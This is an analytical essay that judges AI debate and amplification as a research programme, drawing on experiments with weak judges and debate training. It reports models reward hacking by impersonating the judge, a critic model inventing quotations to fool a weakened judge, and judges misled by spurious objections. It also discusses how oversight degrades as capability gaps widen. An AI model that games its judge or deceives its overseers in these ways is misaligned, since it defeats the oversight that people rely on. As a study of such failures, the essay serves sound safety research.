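Hiding a text from the judge may be a poor way to simulate debaters who are more capable than the judge. Suppose the question is why a character left town, and the honest debater shows the judge the line in which she says why. The judge had not seen that line but understands it as well as the debater does. A judge supervising a more capable system, however, may read the decisive line of code and not see why it matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the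 passage too, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments.

### When the judge sees everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debates between stronger AI models with weaker models as judges. Besides reading comprehension, they included mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser whom the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. But when judges saw the same material as the debaters, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering alone. More capable debaters improved the judge's accuracy, though by less than in the earlier reading experiments.

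This was a setback for the programme. If a judge can do as well alone, debate adds nothing to supervision, even if it works better than listening to someone who may be lying. The obvious defence was that the debaters were not yet good enough, but that would have been ad hoc if nobody had said how good they needed to be.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposed a more exact condition in 2026. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison setup, the adviser defended its own solution, so no model had to argue for an answer it rejected. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

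| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions, and their false approval rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because approving a wrong solution trains a system to repeat its mistake. In the other two pairings, the debater was also better than the judge at solving the problems, but the critic did not help. The two groups differed in whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and whether the judge checked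 the critic's claims.

The condition is progressive in Lakatos's sense because a developer can measure both things before any debate and predict whether debate will help. But it rests on only five pairings and should now be tested on new ones. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so it was more like an independent reviewer than an opponent trying to win. The result therefore supports adding a critic more than it supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

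In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported the main test in which human judges had nothing hidden from them. The founders had suggested a similar experiment in 2018, to see whether debate reduces bias on a subject where people's unaided answers are biased. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of opposing claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Each judge chose a claim, read one debate and chose again.

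Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a separate group, where judges could question a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Only the first change was statistically significant.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than a comparison of the two changes suggests. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. The groups' final scores differ by about nine points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The debate group also started below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. If all 92 judges had ignored the debate and guessed again, their expected score would have been 50 per cent, so about half of the improvement could have occurred without persuasion. Their final score is also not clearly better than guessing.

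Some further findings would be useful if they hold up. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who had read a debate and found that 61.3 per cent were right, rising to 74 per cent among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Supervisors might therefore keep the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. Combining judges' verdicts by vote raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

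Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered, to see whether they had learned something more general. These judges were right 58.4 per cent of the time, about as often as those asked about the debated claim. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the experiment was too small to tell, because the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

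The same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. When the researchers gave the judges no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, which may be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48. In training, companies would use AI judges for nearly every verdict. If debate helps people but misleads these models, the judgment premise survives, and developers lose the cheap substitute for human judges that makes the method affordable.

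### What happens when systems train to win

None of the experiments without a hidden text described so far trained the models, but the 2018 proposal was a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, is the closest test of it. A team at Google DeepMind trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge and did not change during training. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

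In the comparison condition, a system called Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, a second system called Bob criticised the solution in at most 100 words before the judge decided. The judge ruled eight times on each exchange. If six verdicts favoured Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. A single model learned both roles.

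Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. She wrote comments in which she pretended to be the judge or a critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that the same effect occurs in the game of Go, where a program that trains only against a weak opponent of fixed strength picks up bad habits and then loses badly to a strong one.

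With Bob, these tricks did not become dominant, and the judge remained about as reliable as before. Alice's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate thus closed about 45 per cent of the gap, though this was a gain of only about two percentage points. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob. A developer who cannot check the answers does not know when to stop training, and without Bob, training past the peak made the system worse.

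This can fairly be counted as a success for the programme, because Irving and colleagues had proposed self-play eight years earlier. The method also beat two alternatives that had no opponent. Alice learned to cheat even faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side, and requiring her to number her steps did not help either.

The success depended on limiting the length of Bob's speeches. Without a limit, he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length, and the researchers think that training by debate will usually end this way unless the rules restrain the players. The original game already consisted of short statements, so the word limit follows from the programme's own rules and isn't an ad hoc patch. However, the limit also stops Bob from explaining a subtle error at length, and the errors that people most need help with may be subtle.

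Other results are less favourable to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because he was rewarded for attacking them and learned to do so. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. In another experiment, they rewarded Bob for convincing the normal judge of the truth, whichever side that was on. A separate test showed that he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he made slow progress at the different skill of convincing a judge less capable than he was.

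The experiment is also less direct evidence on the fourth prediction than it may seem, because the judge's accuracy stopped falling but did not improve. A concurrent study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Wells and colleagues, 2026), separates solution quality from judge accuracy more sharply. It found that solutions improved while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The model in that study could already solve most of the problems before training, which may explain part of the difference. Developers who care only about the solutions could perhaps tolerate a judge that gets worse, but the argument for safety relies on the judge's verdicts.

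It is also unclear whether the two sides have to train against each other. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training any model. For each question, its researchers made more than 52,000 calls to a model to sample 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They could then imitate a debater with more training by choosing whichever of several samples the judge rated highest.

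Choosing solutions this way without a critic sometimes made them less accurate, because the judge preferred wrong solutions that looked convincing. Adding a critic generally fixed this. Choosing better critiques made no further measurable difference, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. The DeepMind team concluded the opposite, because in its preliminary runs a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

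Both findings could be right, because picking the best of 10 or 20 samples applies far less optimisation pressure than a long training run, in which Alice has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia's main results also rest on only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit. The disagreement matters because the programme's explanation of why debate works requires an opponent that improves. If a fixed critic were enough, developers would still have a useful tool, but there would be less reason to attribute its success to self-play.

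The newer protocols have had one early trial. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small language models on questions from QuALITY to play prover-estimator debate, the version designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not reach a good equilibrium even when the rewards have one. They say the small size of their models does not fully explain the failure.

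That denial is hard to accept on this evidence. The experiment started from a model with about one billion parameters, far smaller than those in the other recent experiments. Even before training, the model sometimes failed to state a probability, and the protocol relies on probabilities. The trial gives reason to worry about which equilibria training can reach, but it provides little evidence about how capable models would play.

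### Stronger systems and longer debates

A method for supervising superhuman systems has to keep working as the gap between judge and debater widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which a weaker AI system tries to oversee a stronger one. They rated the players by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in the other games, which involved the party game Mafia, hidden faults in code and a war simulation.

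*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* stresses both that debate did best at a fixed capability gap and that success declined in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. The ranking of the games may partly reflect how hard each one is for the weaker side. The decline is harder to explain away, and it limits the prediction that skill helps. Better debaters may improve a judge's accuracy when the two debaters are equally skilled, but that does not mean a judge can oversee any system, however capable.

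The prediction that longer debates work better has done worst in experiments. In theory, debate gets most of its power from having many statements, and a solution with one critique has only two. Yet in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing all the later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. Arcadia Alignment found that a reply to the critic raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on proofs in Lean. On those proofs, letting the first system think for longer helped more than a debate of the same total length.

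The best evidence for longer debates comes from the DeepMind experiment with the weakened judge. Letting Alice answer Bob's critique raised her accuracy close to what two statements achieved with the normal judge, for whom the extra statement had shown no advantage in early tests. This fits the idea that a weaker judge gains more from a longer debate, although the speeches got worse, with both sides using capital letters and making accusations.

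Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that current models "can't get beyond a couple of turns" of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy decays. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. He concluded that today's experiments do not yet resemble debates between superhuman systems. This is a reasonable explanation of why extra turns add so little, but it also protects the prediction from every negative result so far, as the negative heuristic does. Anyone who accepts this explanation should discount the positive results equally, because they too come from debates of only a few turns.

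The table shows the status of each prediction. "Corroborated" means that the prediction passed a test it could have failed.

| Prediction | Made | Main tests | Result | Corroborated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who see only parts can answer whole questions | 2016 | Ought's trials; book summaries (2021) | The relay failed, and participants caught some false arguments; about 5% of summaries matched the human average | Weakly |
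| Debate beats a single adviser | 2018 | Michael and colleagues (2023) | 84% against 74%, with a hidden text | Yes, with a hidden text |
| | | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*; Carro and colleagues | Gains in three of five pairings; people improved, but their lead over the adviser group may be chance | Partly, with nothing hidden |
| Better debaters make judges more accurate | 2018 | Khan and colleagues (2024); Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Clear gains with a hidden text, smaller ones across a wider range of tasks | Yes, with a hidden text; weakly otherwise |
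| Training to win makes judges more accurate | 2018 | *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Accuracy rose with training | Yes, with a hidden text |
| | | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | The judge stayed reliable but did not improve; solutions got slightly better | Partly, with nothing hidden |
| Longer debates settle harder questions | 2018 | Tests of added rebuttals (2026) | No gain in most model pairings, a gain with a weakened judge, a loss on Lean proofs | No |

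## Objections to reading this work as a Lakatosian programme

The five predictions suit Lakatos's method because an experiment could have contradicted any of them. Most work on amplification and debate instead produces protocols or theorems about them. A protocol is a set of rules, which can be useful or useless but not true or false, and a proved theorem stays true whatever anyone later observes. Lakatos developed his tests for theories that predict events such as comets and eclipses, so a critic could object that a protocol is "progressive" only metaphorically.

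The best reply is that Lakatos himself called Carnap's work degenerating, even though it predicted no observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have thought of degenerating philosophical programmes before degenerating scientific ones. He also welcomed the idea that mathematics has a structure like science's, in which axioms play the part of theories and a false consequence counts against them. His method can therefore apply outside physics, but anyone who applies it there has to decide what takes the place of a new fact.

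### What could count as a novel fact

Lakatos first called a prediction novel only if neither a rival programme nor common opinion already led people to expect it. That definition would have denied Einstein credit for explaining the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about. Lakatos later accepted his co-author Elie Zahar's amendment, under which a known fact also counts as novel if no rival predicts it and the programme's core was not devised to explain it.

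A proof that a judge can settle a wider class of problems could count as a novel fact, but this standard is too easy to meet, because theorists choose the assumptions as well as the rules. By this standard, almost every major repair was progressive. The 2018 theorem reached PSPACE, cross-examination extended this to NEXP, and later proofs covered debaters with limited computing power.

Zahar's amendment makes the test for novelty stricter for protocols, because it excludes any result that a protocol was designed to produce. The NEXP result counts as novel because it was an unplanned by-product of cross-examination. The match between stability and a quantity that complexity theorists already used was also unplanned, so it counts too. The sensitivity protocol's resistance to obfuscated arguments does not count, because its designers built the protocol to resist them.

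Another candidate is an experimental result that somebody had predicted. The original game does fairly well by this standard, particularly in experiments that hid a text from the judge. However, all five predictions date from 2018 or earlier, and no prediction from the protocols against obfuscation has yet been confirmed.

Irving described to 80,000 Hours what such a prediction might look like. Theorists would identify an obstacle and prove in a simplified setting that one algorithm overcomes it and another does not. A small experiment would then show the same difference, and an AI company would try to reproduce it on its own systems. For example, ordinary recursive debate should lose accuracy when debaters can use arguments like the one about the product of two secret primes, while the sensitivity protocol should not. If both did equally badly, the theory would be missing something important.

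The third candidate is a protocol that works when a company trains a real system. The programme has had little success by this standard. The closest case is Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, in which a critic kept training stable but improved the solutions only slightly. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight would work, even for a toy model of a system with superhuman heuristics.

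| What counts as a novel fact | The original game and early rules (2018–2020) | Protocols against obfuscation (2024–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about a wider class of problems | Progressive | Progressive |
| An experimental result predicted in advance | Progressive, mainly with hidden texts | New content, but no confirmation |
| Success in real training | One partial success | One early failure, with small models |

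The experimental standard is the fairest of the three. Proofs alone cannot show that real people and real AI systems behave as the theorems assume, and success in real training depends on many things besides the core, as the disagreement over fixed critics suggests. Under the experimental standard, a theorem can still contribute to theoretical progress if it leads to a prediction that earlier versions did not make.

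### Whether anyone protected the core

Lakatos wrote that a programme's core is irrefutable "by the methodological decision of its protagonists". The founders of amplification and debate did not announce such a decision. They called the reliability of human judges an empirical question, and their later careers suggest they meant it. Christiano turned to a different problem in 2021, and in 2026 Irving co-founded an organisation that treats debate as one of several approaches.

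Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. That December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of a camera, the system may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but people watching the footage will say that it is safe.

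Training on people's answers could produce a system that reports the information it has about what happened, or one that reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both systems give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so the training does not favour the first.

A natural response from amplification and debate is to give the people more help. For example, a debater could point out that the diamond in the footage casts no shadow. The 2021 report asked what to do if no such help is enough because the system understands the vault in terms that people cannot learn. It therefore starts from a case where the decomposition premise fails.

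This departed from the core, although the problem had come up inside the programme. Universality already required overseers to recover what a system knows but does not state, and in 2018 Christiano had treated access to a system's internal workings as an extra problem to solve alongside amplification. The work could also return to the protective belt, because if somebody found a way to make systems report what they know, the judge in a debate could use those reports as evidence.

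But a programme can outlast the departure of a founder, as one of Lakatos's examples shows. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. He knew of many exceptions but blamed them on impure samples, and his followers spent decades improving purification methods. Jean Stas, tired of the effort, concluded in 1860 that the idea had no foundation. Jean-Charles Marignac accepted Stas's measurements but denied that they settled the matter.

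Chlorine, for instance, has an atomic weight of about 35.5. Physicists later found that it is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of roughly three to one, which averages to about 35.5. Stas was right about the measurements and about chemical purification not removing the exceptions, but the programme was partly right too, because the individual atoms have weights close to whole numbers.

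After Christiano's change of direction, other researchers likewise continued to repair debate while leaving the human judge in place.

Sequent, the organisation that Irving co-founded, poses a harder problem for this reply, because he is one of those who stayed. Its other founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. *Import AI 461* (Clark, June 2026) quoted Sequent's description of most AI companies' methods as "essentially reactive". Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Sequent wanted to find reasons to expect the system's good behaviour to carry over to situations that its developers cannot control. It planned to pursue this through several bets on theory and experiments, "all of which could fail".

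Debate falls under one of these areas, scalable oversight. Others include learning theory, game theory and the study of personas, the characters that language models adopt. The organisation has since changed its name to Resolution, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder, and $108 million of its grant is fixed, while the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

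This portfolio is best understood as a hedge. Resolution's staff have not abandoned the core, because they still work on oversight by debate and amplification. They clearly think the core may be false, but Lakatos's rule covers how people respond to failures in their research, not how they divide their money. A fund can invest in two competing drugs while the scientists behind each one keep trying to make it work.

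Some of the other bets are also ordinary work on debate's protective belt. For example, a theory of which equilibria training can reach would supply an assumption that debate needs. Sequent's founders cited frequent exchanges of this kind as a reason to have one organisation. If separate groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get only six exchanges.

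The objection is still partly right. Resolution also aims to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and the launch post gives the possible need to "yell" about them as a reason to stay outside the AI companies. People who count a refutation as a result are less committed to their core than the Newtonian in Lakatos's story. In this reconstruction, we can claim that researchers protected the core through the repairs they chose, but not that they thought it beyond doubt.

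### Two other candidates for the core

If nobody declared a core, another reader could choose a different one. One alternative is the requirement that aligned systems stay competitive, meaning they cost little more than unaligned systems and work nearly as well. The argument for it is that companies will otherwise build unaligned systems. Christiano had long wanted his methods to meet this requirement.

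If competitiveness is the core, human judgments and the splitting of questions move into the belt, where researchers can replace them. Christiano's work after 2021 then continues the same programme, because he still wanted a method that companies could afford. But the founders' willingness to let a system say "I don't know" then threatens the core, because a system that declines a fifth of all questions may lose customers to an unaligned one that answers them.

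A hard core that requires alignment methods to be competitive fits Christiano better than Irving. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He suggested that during a temporary pause companies could use methods that are two to ten times slower, so a three-month training run would take six to 30 months. By asking governments to make room for such methods, he treats competitiveness as negotiable. The requirement is also a goal, and it includes no prediction about how anyone could achieve it.

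The other alternative is the claim that AI systems can safely supervise their successors. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes a related goal, an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build the MVP first and use it for the remaining work. The MVP might help even if people could not succeed without it.

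That is a reason to try this route, but it doesn't show that supervision will work at each step. Irving described the difficulty to 80,000 Hours. If developers already had a perfect superintelligent model, it could supervise the training of all the weaker models. But the weaker models come first, and nobody knows whether their guidance will be good enough for the stronger ones.

| | Core: human judgments on small steps | Core: competitiveness | Core: AI supervises its successors |
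|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | Core | Belt | Belt |
| Splitting questions into steps | Core | Belt | Belt |
| Cost compared with unaligned systems | Belt | Core | Belt |
| Errors that build up between generations | Core | Belt | Core |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Rival or addition | Same programme | Same programme, if it helps supervision |
| Character training | Rival | Same programme, if it is cheap | Same programme |

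The last row refers to training a model to have good values and habits, which a company might do so that the model can help supervise later ones. Under the successor core, obfuscated arguments would count against only one method of supervision, and developers could replace human judges without giving up anything essential. But the theorists have not used that freedom. Even the proposal to look inside the black box of human judgment is meant to better represent what people would say.

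Carlsmith also notes that a system that does expert research could still work under human supervision. He leaves open how far methods such as debate can extend human judgment, but finds it hard to see how they would enable ordinary online workers to evaluate new research in string theory. This doubt applies directly to the core about small steps, whereas a defender of the successor core could choose other supervisors.

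Both alternatives are useful for describing the wider field, but each covers so many methods that the success or failure of amplification and debate would be only weak evidence for or against it. The core about small steps is easier to refute, and it explains why the researchers kept looking for rules that help an honest debater without requiring a better judge. Someone who prefers a wider core should still accept the evidence about debate, but as evidence about one branch.

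### Whether a rival explains the record better

A programme can look healthy until somebody compares it with a better one. To identify the rivals here, it helps to use Carlsmith's distinction between evaluating an AI's output, such as a proof or a research paper, and evaluating the process that produced it. Amplification and debate mainly extend people's ability to judge outputs, while the main rivals rely more on what training puts into a system.

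On the weak-to-strong generalisation view, a tree of small steps does not have to connect each hard question to human judgments. Irving recalled disagreeing about generalisation in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, a co-author of the debate paper who now heads Anthropic. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected an abrupt change somewhere around human level, where none of the earlier data would apply.

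Irving supported this with an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind project of about 2022. The team had trained a model to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided such remarks in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. A supporter of the rival programme can reply that today's models generalise much better. Irving agreed that generalisation probably improves as models become more capable, but he still thought developers relied on it too much.

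Researchers who try to read a model's knowledge from its internals question a different assumption, that the model has to express what it knows as an argument people can follow. Their view explains one kind of obfuscated argument well. In the example of the two secret primes, Alice may have run the remainder test and know that her claim is false. A tool that could read her belief would expose her without anyone having to find a factor. But if she had never run the test, the tool would find no such belief, so this rival explains only the cases in which a debater knows more than its argument reveals.

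Character training is based on the view that judging answers step by step is not the main thing that makes a system safe. According to Irving, Anthropic mostly explains good conduct to its models in general terms and adds a few hard rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deference to people. Both companies hope that a good character will guide a system on questions that people can no longer check.

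Some evidence suggests that traits are connected in this way. Irving described an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without saying it was insecure, and the model began to praise dictators. OpenAI has found that the effects of training on good behaviour can also spread to other situations. But further training can disturb these connections. In one study at the AI Security Institute, training models to be consistent could make their written reasoning harder to read. Another paper found that a lighter form of training avoided this problem.

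If traits spread like this, debate might have a harmful side effect that its theorems leave out. For example, DeepMind's model learned to invent quotations as Bob when the judge was weakened. Character training gives some reason to expect such a model to become less honest outside debates too. Researchers could test this by asking it ordinary questions before and after debate training. Someone who thinks that debaters learn only a game would expect no change, so the two approaches lead to different predictions about something measurable.

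None of the rivals explains the whole record better. Debate's most distinctive success is that an opponent kept the judge reliable during training, and the rivals give no particular reason to expect this. The run without Bob also gives some reason to doubt generalisation from a weak supervisor, because the solutions eventually got worse as their rewards rose. It does not refute weak-to-strong generalisation, though, which often involves training on fixed labels rather than rewards. The rivals explain debate's failures better, especially where a system cannot put what it knows into an argument.

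The comparison between programmes is also less strict than in astronomy. Nobody could combine Newton's account of the planets with Descartes's theory that whirlpools of fluid carry them around the sun. But Irving expects the large AI companies to combine character training, scalable oversight and close monitoring. Sequent's launch post likewise suggests that the study of personas and learning could help researchers decide when to intervene in training, while scalable oversight could help them decide what to aim for. If a mixed system worked well, it might not be clear which programme was responsible. Researchers would have to remove one method at a time to find out.

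### Whether a worst-case objection is a reason to stop

Some researchers think there are already enough theoretical reasons to drop debate. They tell a story about two people entering the field. One studies how to elicit latent knowledge, finds after several months that she has made no headway, and moves to AI governance. The other works on debate and soon has small but tangible results. The researchers present the first as the better judge of her own progress, because the second may have avoided the hard part of the problem.

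Defenders answer that a method can fail in the worst case and still work on the systems people build. They compare this to the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 60 cities there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ trips, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But if the cities lie on a circle and the roads between them are straight, the shortest trip visits them in order around the circle. Supporters of debate hope that useful questions will have similarly convenient structure, at least until AI systems can help find better methods.

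They have also argued that no theorem rules out debate as a whole. That is still true, but the lower bound for black-box judgments now shows that a large family of protocols cannot check delicate arguments both efficiently and reliably. The dispute should therefore depend on how many important questions have only delicate arguments. Collecting real cases could begin to give an estimate.

The 2021 report on latent knowledge rejected a proposal if there was one plausible story about how it could fail. Lakatos would have found this too hasty as a rule for scientific programmes, since Newton's theory also faced counterexamples from the beginning. But a single undetected failure in a superhuman system could be disastrous, unlike an error in a theory of planets. It therefore makes sense to demand much more of debate before relying on it than before continuing to study it.

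Lakatos's verdicts do not settle whether to continue a programme. When the philosopher Paul Feyerabend pressed him on whether scientists should abandon degenerating programmes, Lakatos answered that he offered appraisals, not advice. Feyerabend replied that a standard that gives no guidance on what to do is hardly different from "anything goes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this dilemma as unresolved. A funder choosing between debate and its rivals could therefore reach a clear verdict of "degenerating" and still not know whether to pay for another year of work. That decision would also depend on how much the year costs, whether the next experiment could change the verdict, and how soon companies will need a usable method.
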